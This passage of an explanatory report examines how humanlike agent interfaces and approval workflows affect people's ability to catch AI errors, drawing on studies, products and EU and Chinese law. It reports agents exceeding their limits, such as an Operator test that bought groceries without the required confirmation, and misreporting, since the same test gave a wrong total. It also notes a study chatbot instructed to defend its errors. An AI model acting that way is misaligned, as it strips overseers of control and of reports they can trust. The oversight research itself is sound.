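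Biswas and Lin coded 11 features of the answers, but not whether the chatbot had a name, a persona or a friendly tone, so their study can't show whether a humanlike manner makes people ask fewer questions. All the chatbots were also conversational, so the data include nothing like the clerk's plain log of payments.

### Reports from developers and technology workers

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document on the model's capabilities and risks, described early testers who spoke to its voice mode as if to a companion. This suggests that a voice can prompt a social response even from people who know they are testing software. But people who speak warmly to a system don't necessarily believe what it tells them. The observation also had no comparison group. In the four-week randomised experiment described earlier, voice users were slightly less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than text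 users who spent as much time with it.

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven online focus groups with 30 American technology workers, including engineers, designers, product managers, writers and policy analysts. The four researchers, all at Google, held the groups in October and November 2023. Only four of the 30 participants worked on training models. Most of the others used AI tools or dealt with the results of other people's use.

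Díaz and colleagues grouped the workers' concerns into six hazards:

- extra work for staff who have to manage humanlike systems
- trust that does not match how reliable a system is
- generated material that passes for human work, which helps fraudsters
- a worse experience for users and less contact between people
- differences in knowledge about AI, which make some people easier to mislead
- the replacement of workers

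Mismatched trust is the hazard closest to the clerk's problem. One content manager said that fluent answers make errors harder to notice, and that "if you're not careful you just run with it". The manager gave the example of a chatbot that suggested a blog article on cleaning a microwave filter, when owners have to replace the filter instead. An engineer described a generated Linux command that would have been "horribly dangerous to the system". Both workers knew enough to catch the error, but a focus group could not reveal errors that they and their colleagues had missed.

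In these discussions, "humanlike" often meant fluent language rather than a face or a name. A text log may therefore carry some of the same risk as Maya if a language model writes the reason for each payment. The clerk could read a fluent explanation of why an invoice is due and miss that the invoice is a duplicate.

The workers also described what makes such designs hard to change. One engineer saw no way to write guidelines for humanlike AI without first defining what it is to be human. Another said that guidelines written for one version of a model may not apply to the next. Several said that their companies had no policy, although managers were pressing them to adopt AI. A designer had argued against relying on senior staff's assumptions, because the company's research had found little demand for humanlike output. In the ten-country study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, by contrast,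 about 80% of participants wanted an even more humanlike system.

Another obstacle is that knowledge of the hazards is spread across different jobs. Policy analysts made 27 of the 35 remarks about abuse and fraud, but engineers usually design the tests a system must pass. Companies that build on another firm's model also know little about how that firm developed it.

These focus groups are better evidence of what worries people in the industry than of how often the hazards cause harm. Each session opened with an introduction to humanlike technology, and participants discussed, among other statements, the claim that humanlike AI brings more or new risks, which may have encouraged them to think of some. The researchers asked them not to share confidential information, so the study has little detail on particular design decisions. The chatbots were from 2023, before agents that make purchases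 became common.

### How Dots and Muse present themselves

In September 2026, OpenAI and Meta each launched a personal agent for everyday tasks. OpenAI calls its agents dots. *Introducing dots* shows them as colourful plush characters, and users can customise their own. In *OpenAI's Dots*, the reviewer Voorhees, who tried one in its first week, describes naming it Puck after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*.

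OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots as "proactive personal assistants" that find ways to help before the user asks. According to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), users can reach their dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack, Teams or voice calls, and the dot learns their preferences and way of thinking as they work together.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a secure, private agent that helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas. Ortutay reports in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that people message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, where many also talk to friends and family. It can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for the user.

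Dots are plush characters, closer to the toy robot on Mori's first hill than to a nearly human face, so they are unlikely to cause much of an uncanny response. They are humanlike mostly in how they communicate. A user can give a dot a name, call it and expect it to remember what was said. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that such features made a chatbot seem more human but did not lead people to entrust more money to it.

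OpenAI also presents dots as an extension of the user, whereas Maya is more like a colleague. Theories such as betrayal aversion and social rules concern agents that people treat as separate from themselves. People who think of an agent as part of themselves might check its work as lightly as they check their own, but this is a guess.

### How agents ask for approval

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give dots goals and define what they may do on their own. It also lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that American subscribers can also approve purchases within ChatGPT.

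*Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse similarly makes a plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps to stop Muse from taking online actions the user has not approved.

People can approve one action or a whole class of future actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that names the app and the proposed action. Depending on the action and the account, the user may be able to refuse, allow the action once, also allow future low-risk actions, or always allow supported actions.

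A standing permission can let through more faulty actions than a friendly face does. In the invented example near the start, 100 of 1,000 actions were faulty, and a clerk with a text log accepted 30 of them. Suppose the clerk instead gives standing permission for half of the actions, and faults are equally common in both halves. All 50 faulty actions in that half go through, along with 15 in the other half. The total is 65, compared with 44 for the friendly face without standing permission. If Maya's manner affects oversight in practice, its largest effect may therefore be on whether the clerk grants such a permission. Few of the experiments on humanlike features gave participants that kind of choice.

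Voorhees found that the dot's requests for access "felt natural" and made it comfortable to expand what the dot could do. This is one reviewer's impression after a few days, and a request that feels comfortable may still be one the user should refuse. The app lists the dot's recent activity, but Voorhees could not search the conversation and had to scroll back to find earlier material. This would be inconvenient for anyone comparing an agent's latest report with one from that morning.

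Some evidence also suggests that people tire of approving actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of OpenAI's coding agent sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand or write rules that automatically allow whole classes of commands. Coding agents ask about technical commands in the middle of long tasks, so people may respond differently when an agent asks to buy a television.

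An agent may also proceed without clear approval from the user. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* describes OpenAI's earlier agent. Users could switch from the chat to a view of its actions or its desktop, and take over the work. When this agent asked for feedback and got none, it could in some cases continue. The session record would then show no objection from the user, who may not have seen the question.

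Agents sometimes act without requesting the approval they are supposed to get. The NZ Herald describes a test of Operator, another early OpenAI agent, which was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase. It bought groceries without asking, then reported the total incorrectly as US$19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. A single case doesn't establish how often this happened, but it shows that an approval system can fail before the overseer has anything to judge. When that happens, the agent's face and manner make no difference.

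### Why usage records can mislead

Suppose a firm lets its clerks choose between Maya and the text log and then compares how many faulty payments each group accepts. Careful clerks accept 30% of faulty payments and trusting clerks accept 50%, whichever interface they use. If trusting clerks tend to prefer Maya, the firm might see this:

| Interface | Careful clerks | Trusting clerks | Faulty payments accepted |
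|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 20 | 80 | 46% |
| Text log | 80 | 20 | 34% |

Maya appears to make clerks 12 percentage points more likely to accept a faulty payment but actually has no effect. The firm could adjust for differences it has measured, such as experience, but clerks may also differ in ways it hasn't measured. Assigning the interfaces at random would avoid the problem.

Companies also change many things at once. Dots arrived with plush characters, their own cloud computers, new ways to get in touch and new approval rules. If people approved more of a dot's requests than of an earlier agent's, the reason could be any of these changes, or that the newer agent made fewer mistakes. The users change as well. Ortiz reports that dots were at first available only to Pro subscribers and reached the Plus plan in December 2026, so a shift in the average approval rate that month could come from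 the new subscribers.

The hardest problem is that records don't include errors nobody notices. In the invented example, the clerk caught 70 of the 100 faulty actions with the text log, 56 with the friendly face and 83 with the eerie face. A manager who counted only reported errors would conclude that the friendly agent was the most reliable and the eerie one the least, although all three were the same agent. A fall in reported errors after a firm introduces Maya could mean that the agent has improved or that the clerks are missing more of its errors.

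To tell these apart, the firm would have to recheck a random sample of the payments that clerks approved. In the example, about 3.6% of the payments approved with the text log were faulty, compared with 4.9% with the friendly face. Auditors would need to check about 3,600 approved payments from each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

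## Interface choices for people who supervise AI agents

So far, the clerk has approved Maya's payments one at a time. Agents that work for hours without help also need people to watch them while they run and review the results afterwards. An interface that suits one of these tasks may not suit the others.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

An agent that needs approval for each payment waits until the clerk decides. A slow decision delays the payment but doesn't let it through unapproved, so a firm can judge the interface by the clerk's sensitivity (d′), response bias (c) and minutes spent on each payment.

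An agent on a long run carries on until somebody stops it, so it also matters how soon the clerk notices a fault. Suppose the clerk looks at the run every T minutes and has a probability p of noticing the fault at each look. On average:

delay = T ÷ 2 + T × (1 − p) ÷ p

A clerk who looks every 30 minutes and has a 60% chance of noticing the fault each time takes 35 minutes on average to catch it. If the agent makes one payment a minute and the fault makes one in five wrong, about 7 bad payments go out before the clerk stops the run.

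Finished work is easier to examine. The clerk can sort a day's payments by supplier, put similar invoices side by side and start with the largest amounts. But the firm has already paid, so finding an error helps only if the firm can recover the payment or prevent the next mistake. A firm could measure d′ here too, along with the number of errors found per hour.

### Eight design options

The table sets out what to expect from each option, other things being equal. Most entries are inferences, because few experiments have given people faulty work and a way to check it. In every test listed, participants would review the same payments, some with planted faults, and could open the order book.

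| Option | Acceptance threshold | Discrimination | Best direct test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and first-person speech | Little change, perhaps more lenient | No change expected | "I matched this invoice" from Maya against "Invoice matched" | Staff may mistake the agent for a colleague |
| Face | Stricter if eerie, perhaps more lenient if appealing | Lower if it distracts | The same speech with and without the face | Attention; sound payments blocked if the face is eerie |
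| Voice | More lenient | Lower if speech replaces text | Speech, text, and both together | Listening time |
| Warm style | More lenient | Unclear | The same facts in warm and neutral wording | Extra words |
| Plain action log | Probably stricter than with speech or warmth | Higher if people read it | A log against a conversational report of the same facts | Reading time; harder for poor readers |
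| Stated uncertainty | Stricter for payments marked doubtful | Higher only if the doubt predicts errors | Genuine labels, shuffled labels and no labels | Sound payments held up |
| Reminder that the agent is artificial | Little change for somebody who already knows | No change expected | A reminder, no reminder, and a recent error rate | Interruptions that people learn to ignore |
| Required check before approval | Depends on the check | Higher if the check adds evidence | A second judgement, a second record, and neither | Time on every payment |

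A firm that tested Maya, with all its features, against the log would learn which one its clerks work better with, but not which feature to change. If the clerks did worse with Maya, the voice alone might be the cause, and the firm could then remove it and keep the name.

A clerk who installed the software already knows that Maya is artificial, so a reminder would add little. It could even make the clerk more lenient, if Georgia Tech's explanation of robotic voices is right and people defer more to an agent when they are aware that it is a machine. A reminder of the agent's record would be more useful. A message such as "This agent misread 6 of its last 100 handwritten invoices" directs the clerk to the payments that most need checking, which should raise d′.

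A plain log also helps only if people read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in an online experiment often spent little time on the explanations. A short log with the amount, the order number and any earlier payment to the same supplier might work better than a complete record of everything the agent did. The software that carried out the actions should write the log, because if the agent writes it, a false report can appear there as easily as in Maya's speech.

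### Stated uncertainty

People respond to a model's stated confidence even when it is uninformative. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a language model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with the model's reasoning, which was either sound or flawed. The researchers added a final sentence expressing confidence or doubt to some of the reasoning, regardless of whether it was sound.

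Participants accepted 96% of the answers that included a confident sentence, 84% of those that included a doubtful one and 91% of those with neither. They also accepted more answers with sound reasoning (94%) than with flawed reasoning (86%). In the published example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast even when its reasoning puts the city in California. Somebody who rejected it because the model sounded hesitant would have rejected a correct answer.

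Uninformative confidence can also make an overseer worse at telling sound payments from faulty ones. Suppose Maya's wording randomly moves the clerk's threshold up or down by half a standard deviation. The clerk's d′ is 1.8 for any one kind of wording but falls to about 1.6 across all the payments, because the clerk judges some faulty payments leniently and some sound ones strictly.

A model's confidence may be least informative when people most need it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents and made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an agent's suggestion. When player and agent disagreed, the model's reported confidence was close to chance as a guide. The teams still did better than either people or AI alone. Players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion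 and followed a misleading one in 1.5% of cases. Expert players can evidently manage without a good confidence signal, though someone who knows less about the subject might not.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that reliable uncertainty is harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems. A firm can test its agent's doubt labels by running the agent on old payments and counting the errors among those it marks as doubtful and those it doesn't.

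### Required checks before approval

One way to make people think for themselves is to have them decide before they see the AI's advice. Some earlier experiments supported this two-step workflow. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced overreliance more than explanations did, and in another experiment it made veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with an AI system.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students, participants saw grades, exam results and family background, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system predicted correctly for 11 students and incorrectly for 4. About half of the participants saw its prediction straight away, and the others had to make their own first.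 Within each group, about half also saw the three features that best supported the AI's prediction.

The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step group, which is equivalent to a rise from 50% to 61%. Agreement with the AI in general rose less, and that rise was not quite significant (p = .06). The extra step may therefore have made people slightly worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, as well as more lenient. The two-step group also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes on the experiment compared with 13.8 for the others, a difference of about 10 seconds per student.

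Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into their own choice were more open to the AI's suggestion. The result depends on four wrong predictions, the same four for everybody, so other cases might have produced a different result. The decisions affected nobody's real studies, and participants did not learn whether each decision was right. A firm can't assume that two steps help, though the experiment doesn't prove that they are harmful in general.

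The workflow also changed how explanations affected trust. In the two-step workflow, people who saw explanations reported more trust than people who did not (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5). In the one-step workflow, they reported less (3.09 against 3.25). Reported trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the AI (r = .25). A designer who tested an explanation in one workflow with a trust questionnaire could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other workflow.

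The second step in this experiment gave people no new evidence, since they had the same student data throughout. A check that brings up another record is more promising. If two pieces of evidence are independent and the clerk weighs them well, then:

combined d′ = √(first d′² + second d′²)

Suppose the clerk would have a d′ of 1.8 with the text log alone and 1.5 with only a list of earlier payments to the same supplier. With both, d′ would be about 2.3. At the same threshold as before (c = −0.38), the clerk would accept 94% of sound payments instead of 90%, and 21% of faulty ones instead of 30%. A stricter threshold alone could not improve both figures. But checking the list for 1,000 payments, at 30 seconds each, would take more than eight hours.

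*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested more detailed checks like these with 233 people who used AI to verify factual claims. One workflow made them decide on intermediate steps before reaching a verdict. It helped when the AI's advice was misleading and people thought carefully about those steps, but it did not change their trust in the system. Similarly, the clerk could separately confirm the supplier, the order number and that no earlier payment had been made, but ticking the three boxes without looking would not help.

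A firm can save time by requiring checks only where they are likely to matter. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested three interfaces that used estimates of whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right in each case. One displayed the estimates, another changed the order of the steps, and the third changed how the AI gave its recommendation. All three reduced overtrust without causing people to distrust good advice. But one participant decided immediately whenever the AI agreed with them, which would let through any error they shared with the AI.

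### Signs of overreliance in clicks and scrolling

An interface could also monitor for signs that the overseer has stopped checking. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs among 77 people, mostly students, who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, such as wrong admission prices, and measured how many ended up in people's work. For the ranking task, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot.

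A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches by computer and found five patterns related to overreliance:

- **Copying.** While planning the trip, people who relied on the chatbot too much copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
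- **Reading the task first.** Some people began by scrolling through the task without using the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
- **Going back for each answer.** Some people returned to the chatbot for every item they ranked, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. More independent users read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
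- **Rough navigation.** People who overrelied skimmed the page and pasted in long passages, while others went to particular places and edited them.
- **Hesitating and then accepting.** Some people paused for a long time and typed a question to the chatbot, but ended up adopting its answer.

The last pattern is a warning for the clerk, because asking Maya "Are you sure?" is not an independent check. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors when people questioned them, so doubting an answer did little good unless people checked it elsewhere.

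These patterns are correlations from three particular tasks, and Liu and colleagues did not build an interface that responded to them. Copying doesn't arise when the clerk only approves or rejects payments. More relevant signs for this work might be approving a payment within a few seconds, never opening the order book, or asking Maya about a payment without looking at the record.

Such signs would also produce false alarms. Suppose that 20% of approvals are careless, and that the clerk decides within five seconds in 70% of careless approvals and 30% of careful ones. Only 37% of the quick approvals would then be careless, so most warnings would interrupt a clerk who was doing the job properly. Clerks might also learn to open the order book briefly to avoid the warning. Planting a few test payments with known faults would measure their checking more directly.

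### A talking avatar against a chat window

In a small virtual reality experiment, *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues, 2026) compared an avatar with text as ways to explain privacy policies, which people rarely read. The 21 participants each visited a simulated app shop three times. On each visit, they looked at three productivity apps and chose one or none to install.

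On the first visit, participants had no help. On the other two, they had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which appeared once as a chat window and once as a humanlike figure that spoke and gestured from behind a desk. Both versions came with a panel that rated each app's privacy on ten criteria in red, yellow or green. Participants asked an average of nine follow-up questions. Both versions led them to think more about privacy, mainly as a reason to rule an app out.

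Some participants found the avatar natural and engaging. One "hated having someone stare", and others disliked having to follow its fixed pace of speech. Several wanted to read its answers or look back at what it had said. Participants used the chat window to reread and think over the answers, though some felt overwhelmed by the amount of text.

Freiberger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between engagement and comprehension, but they did not test comprehension. Their evidence is what people said in interviews about how well they had understood. The avatar also lacked the chat window's transcript, and the researchers limited its answers to 25 words, so a talking figure with a transcript and longer answers might have served people just as well as the chat. The experiment included no planted errors, so it can't show which version would make people better at catching a false answer.

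### The case for each kind of interface

The best argument for a humanlike interface is that people can't check what they don't notice, especially during long runs. If Maya gives a short spoken report every 10 minutes, and the clerk has a 40% chance of noticing the fault each time, the average delay is 20 minutes. About 4 bad payments go out instead of 7, even though the clerk is less likely to notice the fault at any one check. But the gain comes from checking more often, which a chime could also prompt the clerk to do.

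Conversation can also be easier than searching. A clerk who wants to know whether the firm has paid a supplier this month can ask Maya instead of setting up a filter. This saves time as long as she answers by showing the payments, because if she only says "no", the clerk has another claim to check.

For people who read poorly, speech may be the only practical way to oversee an agent. Some of Freiberger and colleagues' participants thought the avatar would be simpler and more accessible for them, although the study did not test this with people who had trouble reading. In the experiments where listeners missed more errors than readers, the readers were competent. A clerk with severe dyslexia might leave most of a written log unread. This is a reason to have the log read aloud on request, in a neutral voice and one field at a time, which doesn't require a face or a personality.

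A plain interface makes payments easier to check. The clerk can compare invoice numbers and spot missing order numbers more easily on a screen than by ear. A table also lets the clerk search hundreds of payments after a run, and gives no reason to feel rude about rejecting one. But people may skim a plain interface or give up on it, particularly if the designer has included every detail.

Plain text therefore seems the better default for approving payments and reviewing finished work. The case for speech is stronger in monitoring, where the clerk may be looking at something else when a fault occurs. Speech also suits hands-on jobs where the overseer can't watch a screen.

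### Separating conversation from evidence

A firm may be able to use both a humanlike agent and a plain display of its records. Maya could answer questions in one part of the screen while another part showed the invoice, the order and earlier payments, taken directly from the firm's records. The approve button would be beside the records, so the clerk would have to go there to approve an invoice. If Maya wrongly claimed that an invoice was new, the earlier payment would still appear in the other panel.

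None of the experiments described here compared this design with a conversation alone and a log alone on work that contained errors. Freiberger and colleagues suggest combining an avatar with a transcript in future research, but a transcript records only what the agent said, so it is not independent evidence. Text on the screen would also not necessarily cancel the effect of a persuasive voice, since Cohn and colleagues found that adding a voice to written answers made them seem more accurate.

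Liu and colleagues' participants also worked on a split screen, with the task on one side and the chatbot and a search engine on the other. Many still copied the chatbot's errors, so separating the conversation from the task was not enough to make them check its answers. Because everyone had the same layout, the study can't show whether it helped.

Suppose clerks accept 30% of faulty payments with the log alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 44% with the split design, researchers would need about 183 faulty payments in each group. If 2% of payments are faulty, a clerk who reviews 500 will see about 10 faulty ones, so each group would need at least 19 clerks, and more in practice because decisions by the same clerk tend to be alike. Researchers could shorten the test by planting more faults, but clerks who keep finding errors become more suspicious than they would be at work.

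### Interfaces that are deliberately not human

Some designers would stop making AI seem human, or exaggerate the likeness until nobody could take it literally. Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that chat windows make language models seem like people through turn-taking, pauses for "thinking" and layouts borrowed from messaging apps. They propose alternatives meant to make users think about the system producing the words.

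Interface designs range from metaphors with nothing human about them to designs that are uncanny on purpose. An interface could represent the model as a fire or a generator and display the energy it uses, or as a data centre that shows what it has inferred about the user. So and colleagues' examples of uncanny designs include Eyecam, a webcam in the form of a blinking human eye set in silicone flesh, and an imagined office worker who claps loudly after everything the user types. The discomfort is supposed to make people reflect.

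This design proposal includes no user test and lists effects on overreliance among the things to measure next. The strangeness is meant to draw attention to some fact about the system, rather than to make people uneasy and therefore generally suspicious. To help the clerk, that fact would have to be relevant to checking the payment. A flame that grows with energy use might change how somebody feels about using AI, but it looks the same for a duplicate invoice as for a new one. Clapping for every payment would also soon become tiresome.

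So and colleagues also suggest animations that show what a model is doing while the user waits. A version of this could help with oversight. If the screen showed the agent opening the order book and then the supplier's file, the clerk could see when it had skipped a step. The animation would have to match the agent's real actions, like the displays discussed earlier that are tied to a system's measured state.

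### Laws and company rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on human oversight of AI, but its main provisions on the subject do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

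- understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from some biometric identification systems before anybody acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The article has no rule on giving AI systems faces, voices or friendly wording.

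*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism seems fair, because a clerk who knows all about automation bias may still approve payments without checking them properly when there are 200 to approve before lunch and the interface makes approving easier than checking.

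The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. An agent that only prepares payments to suppliers is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 might never apply to Maya.

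Article 50, on transparency, is more likely to cover her. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission lists chatbots, AI agents and avatars as examples. This duty took effect in August 2026, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms that the Omnibus did not defer it. Since 2 December 2026, providers of older systems that generate synthetic speech, images, video or text have also had to mark that material as artificial, under a separate duty.

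According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require clear and accessible information by the first interaction at the latest. There is an exception when it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI, but another firm, William Fry, notes that the guidelines interpret it narrowly. Maya's provider would therefore be wise to label her as AI even though the clerk already knows.

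Chinese rules specifically for humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and let them leave easily. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display reminders that the content comes from AI, and a notice after every two hours of continuous use. Fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), and the highest are for harm to people's life and health.

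The Chinese rules exclude work assistants and customer service, so they would not cover Maya as long as she only handled invoices. They address emotional dependence, and a notice every two hours would do little to help a clerk find a duplicate payment. Other Chinese rules may be more relevant. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao) lists separate measures on AI agents among the developments of July 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an overview by Chinese lawyers, describes draft rules on digital virtual humans that were open for public comment in the spring.

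Developers have published rules of their own, mostly about what an agent may do. OpenAI's guidance for dots, described earlier, relies on limits the user sets and a separate check before the agent acts. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

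Both requirements matter to an overseer whatever the agent looks like. A stop button is useful only if the agent stops when it is pressed, and an approval screen is useful only if the agent can't pay without approval. But an agent could meet both requirements and still submit a duplicate invoice by mistake, which the clerk would have to catch.
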